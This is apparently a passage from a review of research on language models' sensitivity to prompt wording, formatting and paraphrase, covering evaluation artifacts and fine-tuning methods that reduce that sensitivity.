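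Rewording the instructions lowered success rates by 21 to 52 percent of their original values. The best model, a tuned one with 7 billion parameters, fell from 95.8 to 61.8 percent. An untuned 14-billion-parameter model fell from 82.1 to 60.1 percent, so the tuned model's lead shrank from 13.7 points to 1.7. The untuned models lost some performance on most kinds of rewording. The tuned models handled many changes to the action well but failed when a synonym replaced the object's name, for example when "book" became "novel".

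Yet when given a complete list of objects, the 7B models matched a synonym to the right one nearly 80 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for guessing. RL hardly changed this accuracy. In steps where the target was in view and not yet taken, the trained models picked it up over 90 percent of the time when the instruction used its original name, but only 20 to 56 percent of the time when it used a synonym.

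Some of this hesitation is reasonable. A model told to find a novel may see a book while an object labelled "novel" is still in a drawer it has not opened. Even so, the result resembles the cases in which fine-tuning left an ability in place but made it harder to reach. These models had learned what to do when the instruction matched a label exactly, but they did not reliably use their knowledge of synonyms when the wording differed.

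Specialised training may have a similar effect in medicine. In *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, Ceballos-Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) collected prompts from doctors and tested seven models on clinical tasks. Models trained specifically on clinical data were especially sensitive to the choice of prompt. When models predicted which patients would die, switching between equally valid wordings also changed how much a model's performance differed between demographic groups. The clinical and general models differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not show that clinical training caused the greater sensitivity.

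### Wording, formatting and noise

Researchers use "prompt sensitivity" for the effects of several kinds of prompt change, including rewording a request without changing its meaning, altering the layout but keeping the words, and adding noise by misspelling or removing words. Chatterjee and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models using an index that combined all three, so a change in the index cannot be traced to any one of them.

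Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of prompts: capital letters, spacing, the numbering of options and separators such as colons. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, with one or five worked examples in the prompt. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, but the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

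The gap between the best and worst formats grows with the number tried, so it can't be compared directly with instruction sensitivity. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 7.5 points among ten formats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. That is about half the sensitivity to new wordings that Sun and colleagues found in most of the models they tested, though the tasks and models were different.

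Language models are sensitive to formatting even before instruction tuning. Most of the models in the formatting study were base models, and the performance gaps between formats persisted in an instruction-tuned one. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so the gaps do not arise simply because some formats are better. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14 percent chance that the other model would lead by at least that much in another format.

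Rewording can disrupt comparisons between models even more. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write about 5,000 new versions of the instructions for 25 tasks, and people removed the faulty ones. The researchers then ranked up to 16 instruction-tuned models with each version and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if every wording gives the same order and close to 0 if the orders have little in common. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder tasks, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. For 15 of the 25 tasks, the team found two wordings that gave opposite orders for most pairs of models.

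Each wording was tested on only 100 examples, so some models of similar ability would swap places by chance. The harder tasks also required an exact match with the expected answer, and such strict scoring can exaggerate sensitivity, a problem that *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines. But chance and scoring are unlikely to explain a $W$ as low as 0.27. Rankings also changed when Mizrahi and colleagues used instructions that Sun and colleagues had collected from people.

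Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 percent but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 percent. Google trained both models on the same collection of instructions, so if "lacks" did harm only because it was rarer in training, it should have harmed both. The effect of a word seems to depend on what each model happened to learn from the same data.

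The studies of formatting and rankings used models from 2023 or earlier, so their effect sizes are not reliable estimates for current models. Their designs still matter, because a test with a single instruction can produce a ranking that another reasonable instruction would overturn.

Adding noise to an instruction tests something different from rewording it. Mizrahi and colleagues describe earlier work that tested models on faulty instructions, including some written to resemble those of non-native speakers. A lower score on such an instruction may mean that the model is brittle or that the instruction is harder to understand. A clear rewording should leave the difficulty unchanged, so a drop in performance is easier to interpret.

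Some rewordings also change the task. Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, gave six tuned models the same sentences in two forms. One was multiple-choice question answering, which the models had been trained on. The other was relation extraction, which they had not been trained on and which required them to label the relationship between two names. Flan-T5 11B scored about 10 points lower on average on the unfamiliar task, and its scores varied more between wordings. The difference can't come from the sentences, since both tasks used the same ones. But the multiple-choice version also wrote out each possible relationship as a full sentence, while the relation extraction version used labels such as "per:employee_of", which may explain part of the gap.

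### Paraphrased test questions

Newer studies reword the questions instead of the instruction. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested two 7B assistants on about 600 school science questions from the ARC dataset. Each model answered the original questions and versions paraphrased by the other model, with the answer options unchanged.

| Model | Easy: original | Easy: paraphrased | Hard: original | Hard: paraphrased |
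|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 84% | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84% | 74% | 75% | 69% |

There are at least three possible reasons for these drops. The models may be sensitive to wording, or they may have partly memorised the original questions and answers in pretraining. Navarro Carranza did not check whether the questions were in the training data, but did find on inspection that some paraphrases changed the meaning. A six-point drop on 300 questions is a net loss of 18 correct answers, so a couple of dozen faulty paraphrases could produce it.

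If a model has memorised the test, its score on the original questions is too high, and its score on paraphrases is closer to its real ability. If it is only sensitive to wording, the original is one wording among many, so others should sometimes give higher scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares accuracy on the original questions with the range of scores from 1,000 samples of paraphrases. More models tended to score higher on the original questions than on the paraphrases when the benchmark was older and had had more time to leak into training data. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant.

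In the same study, paraphrasing changed the models' scores but mostly preserved their ranking, unlike in Mizrahi and colleagues' experiments. This may be because the study paraphrased each question separately, whereas Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instruction for a whole task. An instruction that confuses a model lowers its score across the task. With separate paraphrases, some help and others hurt, so much of the effect averages out.

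Memorised answers are less likely to distort the comparison when only the instruction is reworded. Sun and colleagues used the same test questions with familiar and new instructions, so a model that had memorised a question would have had that advantage in both cases. Studies that reword the questions themselves could test for memorisation more cleanly by also using questions written after the model's training data was collected, with people checking several wordings of each. If models consistently did better with the original wording on old questions but not on new ones, that would suggest memorisation. Similar variation on both would suggest sensitivity to wording.

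## How much of the sensitivity to wording is real, and what reduces it

A model's score can depend on the wording of an instruction even when its answers keep the same meaning, because a scoring method may recognise a correct answer in one form and miss it in another. *Flaw or Artifact?* examines how much of the measured sensitivity arises this way. The study tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt wordings for each benchmark. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and judged whether the response matched. On five of the benchmarks, the study also scored the responses with the usual automatic method.

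The choice of scoring method mattered most for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With automatic scoring, the model's accuracy ranged from 25 percent, the level of guessing, to 90 percent depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

The automatic method for multiple-choice tests took the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability, rather than using a written response. But some wordings labelled the options with letters, others used numbers, and some asked for the choice in a whole sentence. When a model is about to start a sentence, the probabilities of the bare options may be poor evidence of the answer it would give. Sun and colleagues also compared option probabilities when they tested unfamiliar instructions, so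 part of the sensitivity they found may come from the scoring.

Methods that compare text can fail too. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the automatic method scores answers by shared words, so "fifty years" gets only half credit if the reference answer is "50 years". But a judge is not always necessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the automatic method recognises equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

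Older models show the same effect. Switching to the judge lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised its average accuracy from 37 to 56 percent. Some of the effects reported for models of that generation are therefore probably overstated.

Even with better scoring, some rankings remained unstable. The researchers ranked the four open models under each wording and calculated how well the rankings correlated, where 1 means the same order every time. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 with automatic scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

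### Stable averages and changing answers

Even with perfect scoring, a model's average score can stay stable across wordings while its correctness on individual questions changes. In the same study, three people checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, in all 12 wordings. Across the benchmarks, the model was right in every wording or wrong in every wording on only 73 percent of the questions.

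| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same result in all 12 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 80% |
| GPQA | Gemma-2-9B | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |

The first row is for the same model and test that had a standard deviation of half a point. Changing the wording barely moved the average, but it changed whether the model answered correctly on 7 of the 50 questions.

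As with forgetting, gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others when the wording changes. Suppose rewording never changes a model's result on 900 of 1,000 questions, but on each of the other 100 the model has an independent 50% chance of being right under each new wording. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.25} = 5$ across wordings, which is half a percentage point of accuracy.

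The 73 percent of questions with the same result include some the model always got wrong, so fewer than 73 percent were reliably right. But a single different result in 12 counts as a change, and not every change comes from wording alone. The MATH prompts also had different worked examples, and the annotators disagreed more often about NarrativeQA answers than about most others.

A more detailed measure is per-question variance. If a question has scores $s_1, \ldots, s_k$ under $k$ wordings, with mean $\bar{s}$, its variance is

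$$v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}(s_l - \bar{s})^2$$

If each answer is scored as right or wrong, the variance across wordings of a question is 0.25 when half the wordings produce a right answer, 0.19 when three-quarters do, and zero when all or none do. The average of this variance over questions measures how much individual answers change with wording, even if the overall score does not.

In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) also measured how much of this variation a comparison of average scores would miss. Sadrieh took the gap between the best and worst scores for each question across wordings, then averaged those gaps. The gap between the best and worst wordings' overall scores was, on average, 54 percent smaller than this figure, because different wordings suited different questions. It was more than 70 percent smaller for WiC, a test of word meanings,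 but only 15 percent smaller for HellaSwag, where a few wordings did badly on almost every question.

A high share can arise by chance rather than because particular wordings suit particular questions. If a model is close to guessing, almost any change to the prompt can alter its answer, so with up to 15 wordings it will probably get most questions right at least once and wrong at least once.

### The same model before and after fine-tuning

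To isolate the effect of fine-tuning on sensitivity, Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested the same models before and after SFT on a single task. For a model with weights $\theta$ and a score $M(\theta, I_k)$ under each of $K$ instructions, the study defines instruction sensitivity as

$$S(\theta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(M(\theta, I_k) - \bar{M}(\theta)\right)^2}$$

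where $\bar{M}(\theta)$ is the average score.

The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi ranked 100 candidate passages for each query by how much more likely the model was to output "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages come near the top. Choi trained each model with LoRA on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, always with the same instruction, and then tested it with ten other wordings of it.

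One training instruction was short, and the other defined relevance in detail. The table shows the sensitivity of three Qwen3 models. The values after SFT are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Training instruction | Before SFT | After SFT | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Short | 0.091 | 0.027 | −0.064 (−0.085 to −0.042) |
| 1.7B | Detailed | 0.091 | 0.030 | −0.061 (−0.078 to −0.041) |
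| 4B | Short | 0.033 | 0.014 | −0.019 (−0.034 to −0.007) |
| 4B | Detailed | 0.033 | 0.015 | −0.018 (−0.032 to −0.005) |
| 8B | Short | 0.013 | 0.009 | −0.004 (−0.015 to +0.003) |
| 8B | Detailed | 0.013 | 0.019 | +0.006 (−0.007 to +0.017) |

SFT cut the sensitivity of the two smaller models by more than half, mostly by raising their worst scores. After training on the short instruction, the 1.7B model's score rose from 0.20 to 0.48 with the wording on which it had done worst, but only from 0.48 to 0.54 with the wording on which it had done best. The 8B model was already fairly stable, and both of its confidence intervals include zero, so it is unclear whether SFT made it more or less sensitive.

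The difference between the two training instructions at 8B is more certain. Sensitivity was 0.010 higher after training on the detailed one (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.017), and the difference had the same sign in all three runs. Nearly all of the apparent increase in sensitivity after SFT comes from one test instruction, a single line asking whether the passage answers the query. The model's average score with that wording fell from 0.702 to 0.690, while its overall average rose. Without that wording, its sensitivity would be about 0.013 both before and after SFT. Training on a long definition may have made the model slightly worse at following very short instructions, but Mistral-7B showed no such difference and Gemma-2-9B showed only a weak one.

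Choi also compared two ways of scoring the 8B model on a product-search task. In free generation the model wrote a label, and in forced choice Choi took whichever label the model gave the higher probability.

| Scoring method | Before SFT | After SFT, first instruction | After SFT, second instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

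Sensitivity seemed to rise with free generation but not with forced choice, although average accuracy was almost the same. The model wrote a valid label 99.8 percent of the time, so badly formatted answers don't explain the discrepancy. The differences are small and have no confidence intervals, so they may be due to chance. The test wordings in this experiment included the two training instructions, and each fine-tuned model scored highest on the one it was trained on under both scoring methods, which shows a small but real dependence on wording.

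### Are tuned models less sensitive than base models?

Choi's models were already instruction-tuned, so the results show the effect of further specialisation. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the earlier step by comparing base models with their released instruction-tuned or chat versions. In its study of 50 open models, almost every tuned version was less sensitive to wording than its base model.

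They measured sensitivity inside the model's calculation instead of in its accuracy. An interaction is the extra effect that a group of words has on the answer when they appear together. For two words $a$ and $b$ it is

$$I = v(a, b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither})$$

where $v$ is the log-odds of the correct answer when the model sees only the words in brackets and a mask replaces the other. Suppose $v$ is −2 with neither word, −1.5 with either one alone and 1 with both. Separately, the words would add 0.5 each and bring the total to −1, so their interaction is 2.

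The researchers then changed the prompt and measured how far each important interaction moved, relative to its average size:

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

An interaction that goes from 0.6 to 0.5 scores 0.18, and one that changes sign scores 2, the maximum. Model averages ranged from 1.27 to 1.75, so even the most stable model's interactions changed a great deal. In the case studies, most of the important interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer. The measure therefore detects changes that users would not see, although models with lower scores tended to answer more consistently.

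Other researchers have concluded that tuning barely changes sensitivity to wording or increases it. Sadrieh writes that standard instruction tuning leaves this sensitivity largely intact, but relies on earlier studies and did not test untuned models. Chatterjee and colleagues compared tuned models with untuned ones and often found the tuned versions more sensitive.

| Study | Models compared | Changes to the prompt | Measure | Result after tuning |
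|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Base models and released tuned versions | Mostly letter case and separators | Changes in interactions | Almost always less sensitive |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Base models before and after instruction tuning | Spelling, wording and format | Combined sensitivity index | Often more sensitive |
| Choi | Instruction-tuned models before and after SFT on one task | Wording | Standard deviation of ranking scores | Less sensitive at 1.7B and 4B, unclear at 8B |

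These results can all be correct, because they concern different models, prompts and measures. The type of prompt change probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since Qin and colleagues got the same result in a separate check with paraphrases. But many released chat models also had preference training or RL, so their greater stability may not come from SFT. Chatterjee and colleagues isolated the effect of SFT better, but not the effect of rewording. A clearer test would be to train one base model with SFT alone and have a judge score its answers to many paraphrases of the same questions.

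The best-supported claim so far is that SFT on a single task can make a small model much less sensitive to how people word that task. Whether broad instruction tuning reduces sensitivity to wording in general is unsettled.

### Training on many wordings

An obvious remedy is to vary the instructions during training, as FLAN's developers did with ten templates per dataset. Sadrieh compared this with more elaborate methods by training four base models on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others with new tasks and wordings.

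The table gives each model's average score and then its per-question variance. The score is Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the response in the same order and is close to accuracy when answers are short. The variance covers only questions that the model got right, or nearly right, in at least one wording.

| Training method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 8B |
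|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording per dataset (average of three runs) | 48.2 / 0.128 | 63.4 / 0.036 | 51.7 / 0.136 | 53.6 / 0.032 |
| Many wordings, shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| Consistency loss | 52.1 / 0.124 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| Contrastive loss | 51.0 / 0.119 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Merged gradients | 50.0 / 0.067 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 55.0 / 0.034 |

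Shuffling many wordings together gave the highest score in the table for every model. It lowered per-question variance only slightly for three models and not at all for the fourth. Extra wordings therefore seem to improve a model's average score more than its consistency on each question.

Part of the gain in scores may come from longer training. All the methods made one pass through the data, but a model trained on five wordings saw each example five times. Sadrieh reports that longer training did not help in early tests, but the main comparison did not control for it. The benefit also depends on which single wording a developer would otherwise have used, since the three single-wording runs for Qwen 8B scored between 50.1 and 58.5.

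In an experiment on the two smaller models, training on many wordings gave both higher scores than choosing one good wording did. The wordings that had worked best for each dataset raised Qwen 0.6B's score moderately but lowered Llama 1B's.

### Rewarding agreement between wordings

A consistency loss is an extra term in training that penalises a model for giving different predictions when only the wording changes. Sadrieh used a version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

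$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the model's predictions under two wordings. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under one wording and 0.5 each under the other, the divergence is about 0.10 nats. It is zero when the predictions are identical.

This loss gave Llama 8B the lowest per-question variance in the table, but it gave both Qwen models a higher variance than training on one wording did. The likely problem is transfer, since in the Llama models the loss made predictions agree on new examples of the training tasks, but most of this advantage disappeared on unfamiliar tasks.

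A contrastive loss instead pulls together the model's internal representations of the same example in different wordings and pushes apart those of different examples. Aissi and colleagues had found that this helped RL-trained models with an unfamiliar prompt template. In Sadrieh's experiments, it never gave a higher average score than shuffled wordings, and it clearly reduced variance for only some models.

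One possible reason was that the method aligned representations at the end of the answer, while a deployed model has only the prompt when it starts to respond. Sadrieh therefore moved the loss to the last token of the prompt for the two smaller models. The prompts' representations then separated much more strongly by meaning, but Llama 1B's score fell by 0.4 points and Qwen 0.6B's by 4.4 points, and per-question variance did not improve. Across the other methods, better alignment went with higher scores, but training for it directly did not make the models more robust.

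### Merging gradients across wordings

Different wordings of the same example can push a weight in opposite directions. Sadrieh measured this in Llama 1B by calculating a separate gradient for each wording. For 57 percent of the weights, at least two wordings produced gradients with opposite signs, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

At least two of the five gradients disagree in sign for 57 percent of the weights, but this does not necessarily mean the wordings conflict in a harmful way. If the signs were random and independent, the figure would be 94 percent, so the gradients show considerable agreement as well as conflict.

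Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest 20 percent of values in each wording's gradient. For each weight, it then adds the remaining values across wordings and averages only those with the same sign as the sum. Suppose three wordings give gradients of +4, +3 and −5 for one weight. The ordinary average is 0.67. The sum is positive, so Prompt-TIES leaves out the −5 and averages the other two, which gives 3.5.

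Gradient merging roughly halved per-question variance in the two smaller models compared with the other methods. Relative to training on shuffled wordings, it lowered the average score by about two points for Llama 1B and by less than one for Qwen 0.6B. It did not help with the worst wordings, however. Llama 1B scored 30.4 with its worst wording after gradient merging and 30.9 after training on shuffled wordings.

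The advantage mostly disappeared for the 8B models. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, whose updates may not line up weight by weight. But only the 8B models, which were also the larger ones, used LoRA, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of size. The 8B models also had much less variance to remove.

The result for the smaller models also depends on the scoring method. When Sadrieh compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of generated text, gradient merging gave only slightly lower variance than shuffled wordings: 0.151 against 0.165 for Llama 1B, and 0.063 against 0.064 for Qwen 0.6B. Neither scoring method consistently exaggerates sensitivity. With shuffled wordings, Llama 8B had a variance of 0.15 by option probabilities and 0.03 by generated text, but Qwen 0.6B had a higher variance by generated text.

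### Noisy instructions

Another approach is to damage the training instructions on purpose. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained four base models on about 123,000 examples from Alpaca, Super-NaturalInstructions and Dolly. They removed common words such as "the", or shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelled words, usually affecting about a quarter of the instruction. They varied the share of damaged instructions from none to all.

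When every MMLU test instruction contained noise, models trained entirely on noisy instructions scored only 0.1 to 1.4 points higher than models trained on clean ones. Llama 70B gained the most, from 71.4 to 72.8, and its score on clean test instructions also rose, from 78.1 to 78.6.

Scores did not rise or fall steadily as noise was added to more of the training instructions. Tested with clean instructions on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama 8B scored 63.0 after training without noise, 66.0 with noise in a quarter of the training instructions, 62.7 with noise in half and 66.2 with noise in all. The main results do not include per-question variance, so they do not show whether individual answers became more consistent. They also concern damaged instructions, and a model that copes better with misspellings may still be sensitive to a clear paraphrase.

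Alajrami and colleagues also shuffled all the words in the Alpaca instructions. Llama 8B trained on the shuffled instructions solved 58 percent of the problems in a GSM8K maths test, compared with 56 percent after training on readable instructions. The difference is within the measurement error. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that models can learn to follow instructions from responses alone.

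### Making the prompt more specific

Users can reduce sensitivity to wording without training the model further. Qin and colleagues found that adding one worked example to the prompt made models considerably more stable, and that further examples usually helped less.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) suggest using technical terms and stating explicitly what the response should do. They tested 12,000 instructions, each in its original form and ten variants, and had a model grade the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average grades also had more consistent grades. Software that rewrote prompts to be more specific reduced variation in code generation by 40.7 percent while keeping or improving the average grade.

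The link between high grades and consistency is partly arithmetic. If ten versions of an instruction score 95 and the eleventh scores 40, that one failure lowers the average from 95 to 90 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 17. Some variants added irrelevant background, ambiguity or typing errors, so the study does not measure sensitivity to paraphrasing alone. Rewriting a prompt to be more specific may still be useful, but it can change the request, and the user has to check that the added details are right.

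### Stability that comes from ignoring the instruction

A model can also have low sensitivity to wording because it ignores the user's request. Some fine-tuned robot policies, which turn camera images and a command into movements, ignore the command and perform the same whether it is paraphrased or nonsensical. This can happen if each scene in the training data always comes with the same task, since the image alone is then enough to predict the right movements. Such a policy would have an instruction sensitivity near zero, even though it could not do a different task in the same scene.

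The same problem could affect a language model that is always trained with the same instruction. Choi's models could have learned to judge relevance from the query and passage alone, which would make them less sensitive to wording without making them better at understanding instructions. The study did not test for this. Ignoring the instruction might not matter for a search tool that does only one task, but it would for an assistant.

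A model can also be consistent by being wrong every time. Sadrieh examined six questions on which Llama 1B's answers had varied widely after training on shuffled wordings. After gradient merging, the model gave the same answer in every wording to four of them, and one of those answers was wrong. Leaving out questions that a model always gets wrong does not fully solve the problem, because if a question with a variance of 0.24 becomes one the model always misses, it drops out of the calculation, and the average variance of the remaining questions can fall.

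A test of wording robustness should therefore check that a model keeps its answer when an instruction is paraphrased and changes it when the instruction's meaning changes. To test for that change, the robot could be asked for a different object in the same scene, and a language model could be given the reversed request, as Sun and colleagues did by adding "not".
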